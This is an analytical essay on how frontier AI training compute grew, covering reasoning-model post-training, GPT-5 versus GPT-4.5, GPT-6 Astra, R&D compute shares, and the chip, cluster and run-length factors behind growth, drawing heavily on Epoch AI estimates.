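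The largest runs did not produce the best models. In September 2025 Epoch noted that most state-of-the-art models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Lohn, who had predicted the slowdown, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". The record for training compute therefore shows how much at least one company was willing to use on a model, which can be far more than the leading models needed.

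### The growing number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP

GPT-4 was the first known model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. During 2024, developers announced about two more such models a month, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified over 30. Epoch's list gives numerical estimates for 25 models, and 19 of these estimates are between 1.0 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the figure for Grok 3.

The true count could be higher or lower. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. Epoch's rule is to count a base model and its later variants once, but it lists o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o without knowing which model OpenAI built them on.

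Epoch's list still had 33 models in late 2026, the latest count available. It omits Grok 4, which is far above the threshold, so the count is out of date. If developers had kept announcing two such models a month after June 2025, the total would have reached about 65 by October 2026.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can rise even if the largest runs aren't growing, because chips improve and more companies can afford them. If an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, about 8,300 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in the same time, and the first 100,000 chips at Colossus could train 12 such models at once. That would add 12 models to the count without raising the record for the largest run, while using all the chips for one run would raise the record but add only one model.

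Forecasts also differ depending on whether the threshold is fixed or relative to the largest run. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% CI), with more new ones each year than the year before. When they count only models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, even though they assume that total compute for AI will keep growing by about 4.1x per year. Nearly all of the projected rise in the first count comes from the largest runs moving further above the fixed threshold.

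The number of models above a given compute threshold can keep rising even if companies stop increasing their budgets. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a conservative scenario in which investment in the largest training cluster levels off at about $30 billion. It still projects 61 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, compared with 235 if past trends continue. Chips keep getting cheaper in this scenario, so the largest run can still grow somewhat, but most of the additional models reach a level that others passed years earlier.

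Only the first model to cross a compute threshold shows directly how fast the largest training runs grew. GPT-4 was the first known model to cross 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023, and Grok 3 was the first known to cross 10²⁶, in February 2025. The recorded date for 10²⁶ would be later if xAI had kept its hardware secret, and the true date could be earlier if another company had already trained a model that large without disclosing enough to estimate its compute.

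## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and the compute outside the final run

After GPT-4, the model with the most training compute was often not the most capable one. This was largely because of a training method that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview, the first well-known "reasoning model". Such a model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained o1-preview by reinforcement learning on difficult problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

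This training is part of post-training. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI. A developer could therefore increase post-training compute tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on the new stage instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains".

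OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1's reasoning training took, but Epoch AI estimated it for three other early reasoning models.

| Model | Developer | Compute for reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | About 10²³ | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | Under 10²⁰ | Under 0.01% |

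The Phi-4 figure comes from multiplying 90 training steps by 64 problems per step, eight attempts per problem and about 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives 460 million tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 used about 15,000 times as much. Microsoft and Nvidia needed less compute because they first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 respectively. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI needed when it had no other model's reasoning to train on. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed between 1% and 30% of the compute used to pre-train the models they were built on.

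To measure the gain, Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided by GPT-4o's compute. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about 9x. Across several tests and pairs of models, the results lay between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

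Part of this gain came from compute used to answer questions, which counts of training compute leave out. Reasoning models generate more text before they answer, so they use more compute on every question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. For the Claude models, Epoch AI attributed the gain about equally to training and to longer thinking. If that split holds for a total gain of 10x, each accounts for a factor of about 3, since the two multiply. The gain also varied by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

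### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 would have needed roughly 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, but Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that it had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months before GPT-5.

Epoch based its explanation on the tenfold gain, which it illustrated with hypothetical costs. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, the new methods could give equal performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch warned that the tenfold saving was a rough estimate from limited data and varied between benchmarks.

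Given this saving, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4.5 cheaply, but GPT-5 was not necessarily cheap. OpenAI could have kept adding post-training to the smaller model until the total cost passed $202 million. That would have taken about $182 million of post-training, 91 times the original amount. Epoch cites one estimate that post-training was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate OpenAI would have reached this amount in eight months.

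Epoch's argument therefore also depends on OpenAI being unable to expand post-training fast enough. Each increase requires experiments, suitable problems and ways of scoring the answers, which take time to prepare. Experiments are slower and more expensive on a larger model because the model has to generate its attempts at every problem. That also explains why OpenAI did not simply apply the new methods to GPT-4.5.

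OpenAI was also under pressure not to wait. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Epoch concluded that OpenAI had done as much post-training on a smaller model as it could by August 2025 and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch was unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

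SemiAnalysis gives a somewhat different account, in which OpenAI had less choice about which base model to use. It claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o because of problems with pre-training, which OpenAI has since fixed.

If the claim about GPT-4o is right, it allows a rough check on Epoch's conclusion. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% utilization means 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if GPT-4o took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-5 would have needed more compute in post-training than in pre-training to reach the low estimate for GPT-4.5, 1.2 × 10²⁶.

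The conclusion is much weaker if GPT-4.5 used only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate based on its benchmark scores. A base model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 30% more for post-training, would then match that total.

Epoch believes the GPT-4.5 run lasted from about May to September 2024, so OpenAI planned it before anyone outside the company had seen a reasoning model. Although GPT-4.5 came out after o1, it belongs to the earlier approach, just as GPT-4 belongs to the period before ChatGPT despite coming out after it.

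### The largest run and the best model

Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, like GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That implies growth of less than 1.6x per year for those models. Epoch's rate for the largest runs, 5x per year, would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period.

Frontier compute therefore has two growth rates, one for the largest training run and one for the compute behind the most capable model. Until GPT-4, the two were close enough that analysts rarely had to separate them. They diverged afterwards, and one could show growth speeding up after 2022 while the other shows it slowing down.

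The lower rate is uncertain. Epoch AI cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 as models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute, but its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet extends to almost five times, and its list of large models has no numerical estimate for o3. Grok 4 was one exception to the pattern. It used about 25 times GPT-4's compute and had record benchmark scores at its launch in July 2025, so it was briefly both the largest known model and among the best.

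Scarce chips help explain why other companies did not do the same. Josh You told Transformer that training a hundredfold larger model every two years would require a company to increase its computing capacity tenfold every year, which he considered unrealistic. Training one every three years would still require about fivefold growth a year. Reasoning training offered a way to improve models with much less compute.

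Progress in capability did not slow when growth in the best models' training compute did. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it reported strong evidence in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, and it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Rapid improvement in the best models during these years is therefore poor evidence that their training compute was growing rapidly.

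Nobody can extend the comparison much further with confidence. The difference between the largest models and the best ones became most important after early 2025, but data on closed frontier models are limited for that period, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes.

### Why post-training could not keep growing tenfold

The estimate of tenfold growth every four months is consistent with one comparison OpenAI published. When it released o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, OpenAI showed a chart on which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI argued that the chart must count only reasoning training, because early versions of o1 on the same chart had one ten-thousandth of o3's compute yet solved about a quarter of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little total training could hardly do that.

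Tenfold growth every four months is thousandfold growth per year. The table shows how total training compute would change if post-training compute started at a hundredth of pre-training compute and grew at this rate while pre-training compute stayed constant.

| Months | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Growth of the total in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
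| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 12 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 16 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

For the first few months, the expansion adds little to total training compute. After eight months, post-training takes as much compute as pre-training. The next tenfold increase in post-training compute multiplies the total by 5.5 within four months, and the one after that by 9.2. No company's supply of chips grows that fast. Epoch therefore expected that once post-training caught up with the largest runs, its growth would slow to that of training compute as a whole, which Epoch put at about 4x per year. In 2025 it thought this could happen within about a year, and in September of that year it wrote that the current growth could not last much more than another year.

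Besides chips, developers need enough varied problems that are hard but possible to score, and the gains may be smaller outside mathematics and programming. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of answering takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. If post-training started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, that increase would bring it to 100 times pre-training compute. He concluded that such increases would soon be impractical. In a reply, Epoch AI objected that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

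By 2026 there were signs that reinforcement learning no longer took only a small share of training compute, at least for some models. xAI had described Grok 4 as using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). *Post-Training Is the Moat* claims that the same is now true at the leading AI companies, but one coding model is not enough evidence to establish that.

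Estimates that count only pre-training compute understate growth when post-training's share is rising. Leaving out post-training made almost no difference when it added 1% to pre-training compute, but it halves the total once the two are equal. If post-training rises from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in two years, counting only pre-training understates growth by a factor of about 1.4 per year, so actual growth of 5x per year would appear as 3.6x.

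### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that developers might soon be unable to scale up post-training much further without increasing total training compute. It also expected a return to the earlier growth trend, "though perhaps not for long". OpenAI was about to receive many more chips, and large new data centres were opening in stages. Epoch acknowledged that it could be wrong if developers lacked good training data or suitable problems to train on.

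OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the company's statement that Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, a generation newer than the H100. (PC Gamer writes of 100,000 server racks, but each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so Huang must have meant the GPUs.)

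This supports the first part of Epoch's prediction, although OpenAI has an interest in making its flagship sound large, and "largest" could refer to the number of chips instead of the operations performed. The hardware also makes a smaller run unlikely. A Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so at equal utilization, 100,000 Blackwells would need 66 days to match Epoch's highest figure for GPT-4.5, 100,000 H100s for 165 days.

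The available evidence does not show that Astra returned to the trend of 5x growth per year. At that rate, compute would have grown about 11-fold in the year and a half between GPT-4.5 and Astra. With 100,000 GPUs, Astra's cluster was 2.5 to 6.3 times as fast as the one Epoch estimates for GPT-4.5. To reach 11-fold growth, OpenAI would have had to train Astra for 1.8 to 4.5 times as long as GPT-4.5.

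Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days, which is too short, but it names no source for that figure. OpenAI could also have used far more than 100,000 GPUs, or lower-precision arithmetic, which the chips run faster. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion is not independent evidence, because it is the same number of chips and days multiplied by an hourly price.

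The announcement also doesn't show whether pre-training itself grew. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't break down the compute among them. It therefore can't be used to test Josh You's 2025 expectation that there would be no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

OpenAI's best model is again the one from its largest training run, but that may not be true of the whole industry. Infobae notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beats Astra on several benchmarks, and Anthropic has not said how much compute Fable took.

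### What the final run leaves out

GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took more compute to develop overall. The extra compute went into work before the final run. Developers test methods at small and medium scale, train models that they never release, and use existing models to generate training data. Epoch's definition of training compute excludes all of this work, as did OpenAI's in 2018.

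Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. It started from press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch assumed to be two, so it counted $2 billion for research. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch also estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million in total, or a tenth of the R&D compute spending. These models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, an early version of o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo.

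The share does not depend much on the accounting. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 7%. If the $1 billion was one year's spending, the share would be about 12%.

OpenAI's spending in a single year might be unusual, especially since it had just spent heavily on a new kind of model. Better evidence came in January 2026, when two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute. They had also published most of their models, so researchers could estimate the final training runs separately. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

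| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because companies pay for the research months before a release. They converted FLOP to dollars assuming a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 15 to 35% utilization for pre-training, and simulated many combinations to get a range.

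The individual shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12% (90% CI: 6.4% to 23.5%), but that is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from others, not its own hardware, so its true share is probably lower. Even so, to reach half of R&D spending, the final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, about four times at Z.ai and about five times at OpenAI.

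Companies behind the frontier may spend less on experiments because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu did not think three companies were enough to show whether the pattern holds.

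These are also shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix errors, whereas engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If OpenAI's chips ran at 40% utilization in final runs and 20% in everything else, a tenth of the spending would have bought 18% of the FLOP, which is still a minority.

Synthetic data and larger "teacher" models are harder to account for. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated training data for it. Leaving that compute out understates what it took to produce the small model. Including all of it counts the same compute again for every model that learns from the same teacher.

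Training dependencies between models can even be circular. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek built R1 on V3, but V3 had been trained partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1 based on V2.5. Adding up a whole company's R&D compute avoids double counting, but only if the same company made the models whose outputs it trains on, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on outputs from an OpenAI model.

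### How a broader count would change the growth rate

Counting all R&D compute instead of only final runs would raise the level of compute, but it would change the growth rate only if final runs' share of the total changed. If final runs always took a tenth of R&D compute, every point on the chart would move up tenfold and the growth rate would stay the same. If their share halved over three years, the annual growth factor for R&D compute would be 1.26 times that for final runs, turning growth of 4x per year into 5x. A modest change in the share could therefore matter as much as the differences that earlier studies tried to measure.

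OpenAI is the only leading developer that allows a rough comparison between years. According to Epoch AI, its R&D compute spending rose 1.8x, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is based on a projection that the news site The Information reported during that year. Compute grew faster than spending because newer chips perform more operations per dollar.

The company's computing capacity gives a higher growth rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosures of electrical power into H100 equivalents, and gets 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 4x growth per year. But these totals include inference, the computing that serves users. R&D accounted for almost three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and roughly half of its compute in 2025. Applying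 these shares to year-end capacity suggests that R&D compute grew about 3x in 2025.

OpenAI's R&D compute grew by 2x to 3x in the year when its new flagship probably had a smaller final training run than the previous model, so whether compute rose or fell that year depends on which of the two is counted.

The figures do not support a longer trend. There is no comparable split between R&D and inference for 2023, which leaves only one year of growth. The figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai cover only one year each, too little to calculate a growth rate. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI gives compute spending of $4.1 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on inference. Google and Meta spread their chips across AI research, cloud customers and other services, so even their totals for frontier AI are uncertain. No series exists for the compute that developers use for synthetic data or teacher models.

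OpenAI's capacity figures begin in December 2023, thirteen months after ChatGPT came out. No developer has published a similar series for earlier years, so a comparison of growth before and after 2022 still has to use final training runs.

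## More chips, longer runs and faster chips: what the growth was made of

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip, and utilization. Epoch AI measured how fast each factor had grown among models that ranked in the top 10 by training compute at release, starting from 2018, roughly when growth at the frontier slowed.

It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each factor, as in the regressions for compute itself, and repeated the fit on 500 random resamples. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so if every model had complete figures, the slopes of the factors would add up to the slope for training compute, and their yearly growth rates would multiply to give the growth rate of compute.

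| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile of resamples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Speed of one chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Product of all three, for models with complete figures | 4.27x | 3.58x to 4.93x |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

The first three rates multiply to less than the total:

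1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.6x per year

Epoch attributes the gap to missing data. Some developers disclose the number of chips but not the training time, or the reverse, so each of the three growth rates is based on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch kept only models with all three figures and multiplied them before fitting the line, it got 4.27x, which does not differ significantly from 4.17x. Better utilization may also have contributed to the growth. It rose by about 1.1x per year (90% CI: 1.0x to 1.2x), which would bring the product of the separate rates to 4.0x, but only 22 models had utilization estimates and Epoch left it out.

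Since the factors multiply, Epoch measures each one's share of the growth by its logarithm. More chips account for about 40%, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. These shares changed little when Epoch used the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, although the share from more chips rose to 48% in the top 5. Starting in 2017 or 2019 also made little difference, except that chip speed grew 1.6x per year from 2017 on.

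These are all averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether the mix changed after ChatGPT. Comparing individual runs gives a rough idea. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s, four times as many chips as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, and each was 3.2 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Together, more chips and faster chips account for almost a 13x increase in compute. Grok 3 used 14 or 22 times GPT-4's compute, depending on the estimate, so longer training and better utilization contributed 1.1x to 1.7x in the almost two years between the models.

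OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. From GPT-4 to Astra, chip speed rose about eightfold, and the number of chips rose about fourfold if OpenAI used close to 100,000. In that case, faster chips would have contributed the most to the growth, although they were the smallest factor in the average since 2018. But three runs are a very small sample, and OpenAI may have used considerably more than 100,000 chips.

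### How long a run can usefully last

Epoch AI separately estimates that training time for frontier language models grew by 1.4x per year (90% CI: 1.3x to 1.5x), based on 38 models released since 2020 that ranked in the top five by compute. This is slightly below the 1.53x estimated for all frontier models since 2018, but within that estimate's range. Cottier and colleagues used an older estimate of 1.2x per year. Over four years, runs would become about twice as long at 1.2x per year and five times as long at 1.5x, so the contribution of longer runs is uncertain.

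There is an economic reason to expect runs to stop lengthening, which Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) set out in *The longest training run*. Suppose a company wants a finished model by a certain date and must choose when to start training. If it waits, it can buy better chips for the same money and use better algorithms, but it has less time left to train. Assuming that the company commits to its chips and methods at the start, what it gets by the deadline is:

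result = quality of chips and methods at the start × length of the run

Suppose chips and methods improve at a continuous rate g. For a fixed end date, starting a day later speeds up training by a fraction equal to g times one day, but it also shortens the run by a day, which matters less the longer the run is. The gain and the loss are equal when the run lasts 1/g. Counting only hardware improvements, at g ≈ 0.28 per year, *The longest training run* calculates an optimal length of 3.55 years. When it also accounts for better algorithms, it concludes that runs are likely to stay under 14 to 15 months.

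Epoch AI later updated the inputs, assuming that each year algorithms improve by 3x and hardware performance per dollar improves by 1.35x. At that rate of algorithmic improvement, a developer needs a third as much compute each year to get the same result.

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, so 1/g ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The interval for this limit runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because algorithmic progress could be from 2x to 6x per year. If training times keep growing at 1.4x, they will reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

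The limit is soft because the result changes slowly near the optimum. On the same assumptions and with the same deadline, a 12-month run would end up only 6% behind an 8.6-month run, and an 18-month run 30% behind. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid runs much longer than a year, but little reason to stop at exactly nine months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI treats one year as the practical maximum and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2029 (90% CI: 2026 to 2036).

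The 2023 critique *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* objected that developers do not make decisions this way. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, said that they and other researchers generally do not tune their runs for compute per dollar or think much about waiting for better hardware. The critique called the model flawed but found its upper limits plausible. The objection also matters less if competition is strong, since a company that trains for too long can fall behind companies that start later, whether or not anyone did the calculation.

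The assumption that everything is fixed at the start seems to me the weaker point, as Epoch AI partly acknowledges. It leaves growing budgets out of its main calculation because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips mid-run with some engineering effort. If developers could also adopt better algorithms without starting again, they would lose less by starting early, and longer runs would make sense.

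Recent runs may already be shorter than the trend implies. A trend that reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 implies runs of about seven months in late 2026. If Infobae's unsourced figure of 90 to 120 days for GPT-6 Astra is right, OpenAI trained its largest model for about half that time, and no longer than it trained GPT-4.5.

Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to the annual growth in training compute. When runs stop getting longer, growth of 5x per year would fall to about 3.6x unless companies expanded their clusters faster.

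### Clusters and chips before and after 2022

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examines how fast companies can expand their clusters. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each on a single campus, and fits a line to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they opened. Peak speed at 16-bit precision grew by 2.5x per year (90% CI: 2.4x to 2.7x), while the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew by 1.6x per year. For training runs, Epoch's growth rates for chip numbers and chip speed multiply to almost the same figure, 2.4x per year.

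As with training compute, the measured growth rate depends on the starting point. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit, but that is growth of only about 1.9x per year. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but left them out of the fit because there was too little data from those years. These early machines mainly served scientific research, so they are a poor baseline for commercial training clusters.

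The dataset also covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues fitted one line to the whole period, so their fit cannot show whether clusters grew faster after 2022.

In a newer series, Epoch AI tracked the world's largest AI data centre from August 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's launch, when the investment boom began to deliver finished buildings. The computing speed of the largest site, measured at 8-bit precision, grew by 3.3x per year. A rough comparison from the study by Pilz and colleagues is 3.0x per year, for company-owned systems at the fastest precision their chips support. The difference is small, and the newer rate comes from ten data points. When Epoch varied those points within their likely errors, it got rates from 2.3x to 5.1x. This is not much evidence that the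 largest sites grew faster after ChatGPT.

Chip sales, however, clearly did accelerate. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5x per year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly 6x and links the surge, led by Nvidia's new H100, to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

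Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Google added computing power equal to about 91,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the same quarter of 2023. H100s made up almost nine tenths of the increase. Nvidia's sales had grown by only about 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, at the end of the chip shortage, so the surge also started from a low base.

Epoch AI's estimate for growth since 2022 as a whole is 3.3x per year (90% CI: 2.7x to 4.1x). The same page presents this as growth in total computing capacity, but Epoch fitted the line to quarterly sales, so it is really an average of the surge and the slower years that followed. One year at 6x and two years at 2.5x give about the same result:

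(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3x per year

Sales and installed capacity can grow at different rates. After a surge, recent sales are large compared with everything sold before, so the total can keep growing quickly even as sales slow. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power about tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

The best available baseline for the years before ChatGPT is Nvidia's installed computing power, which Epoch AI estimates has grown 2.3x per year since 2019. That average includes at least part of the H100 surge, so growth before 2022 was probably slower.

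The growth rate for clusters is lower than the 2023 rate for chip sales mainly because it describes individual sites. When chip sales rise sixfold, companies can build more clusters as well as larger ones, and they can use the extra chips to serve users. Clusters and recent chip sales have both grown by 2.5x per year, but this is a coincidence. The cluster figure is the average growth of the largest systems over six years, while the sales figure covers all AI chips since 2024.

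Developers also buy chips some time before they release the models trained on them. OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 before the surge began, so the surge cannot explain that model's size. xAI opened Colossus in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s and released Grok 3 the following February. If ChatGPT caused faster growth in training compute, much of the effect would therefore appear only from about 2024 on, when developers were disclosing less about their largest runs.

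It is too early to tell whether growth in chip supply is slowing again. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Getting from 3.5x to 5x per year

Larger clusters and longer runs together do not explain the growth rate for frontier language models:

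2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5x per year

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5x per year since 2020. The table multiplies several growth rates from Pilz and colleagues by 1.4x to account for longer training runs. Better-chosen cluster data closes part of the gap between these results and Epoch AI's estimate, because companies train nearly all the largest models and have moved to less precise arithmetic.

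| Measure of hardware speed | Growth per year | With runs 1.4x longer each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fastest systems, 16-bit | 2.5x | 3.5x |
| Fastest company-owned systems, 16-bit | 2.7x | 3.8x |
| Fastest company-owned systems, at their fastest precision | 3.0x | 4.2x |
| Speed that the largest training runs needed | 3.4x | 4.8x |

The third row matches the 4.2x per year that Sevilla and Roldán found for frontier models from about 2018 to May 2024. Pilz and colleagues found no significant difference between the last two rates (p = 0.18). They calculated that the largest company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required, assuming 40% utilization, so developers could have scaled up somewhat faster than their clusters grew. But some runs had less spare capacity. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 chips, roughly all that Colossus had at the time.

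Each step to lower precision provides a one-time gain in speed. Closing the gap between 3.5x and 5x takes an extra factor of 1.43 every year, so the doubling in speed from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would cover the gap for about two years. Much of this gain may already have been used, since Epoch AI understands that the major developers now widely use 8-bit formats for training. Utilization gains are similarly limited, since going from 30% to 50%, the full usual range, would multiply compute by 1.7 and cover the gap for about 17 months.

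Training across several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could add more compute. But Epoch AI says that linking separate data centre campuses into one cluster is uncommon and has been demonstrated only below frontier scale, so those clusters may have been close together. Companies may soon need to try it at frontier scale, because Epoch expects no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Electricity is another reason to spread training across sites. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every year, and calculated that on this trend the largest would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

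Higher spending accounts for most of the growth. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models rose by 2.4x per year from 2016 to 2023, and Epoch AI's late-2026 dashboard gives a rate of 3.5x per year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 60% of compute growth if spending grows by 2.4x per year and compute by 4.2x, and almost 80% if the rates are 3.5x and 5x. The rest comes from cheaper computation. On the same dashboard, computation per dollar has improved by 1.49x per year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5. Part of the gain from faster chips also came from spending more on each chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, after inflation.

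A developer can also use a larger share of its chips for a single run. OpenAI does not seem to have done this with Astra, which used 100,000 Blackwells. These equal about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 used 10% to 25% of the company's capacity at the end of 2024, based on Epoch's range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. OpenAI could therefore train a model several times larger without buying more chips, but it would have fewer left for research and users.

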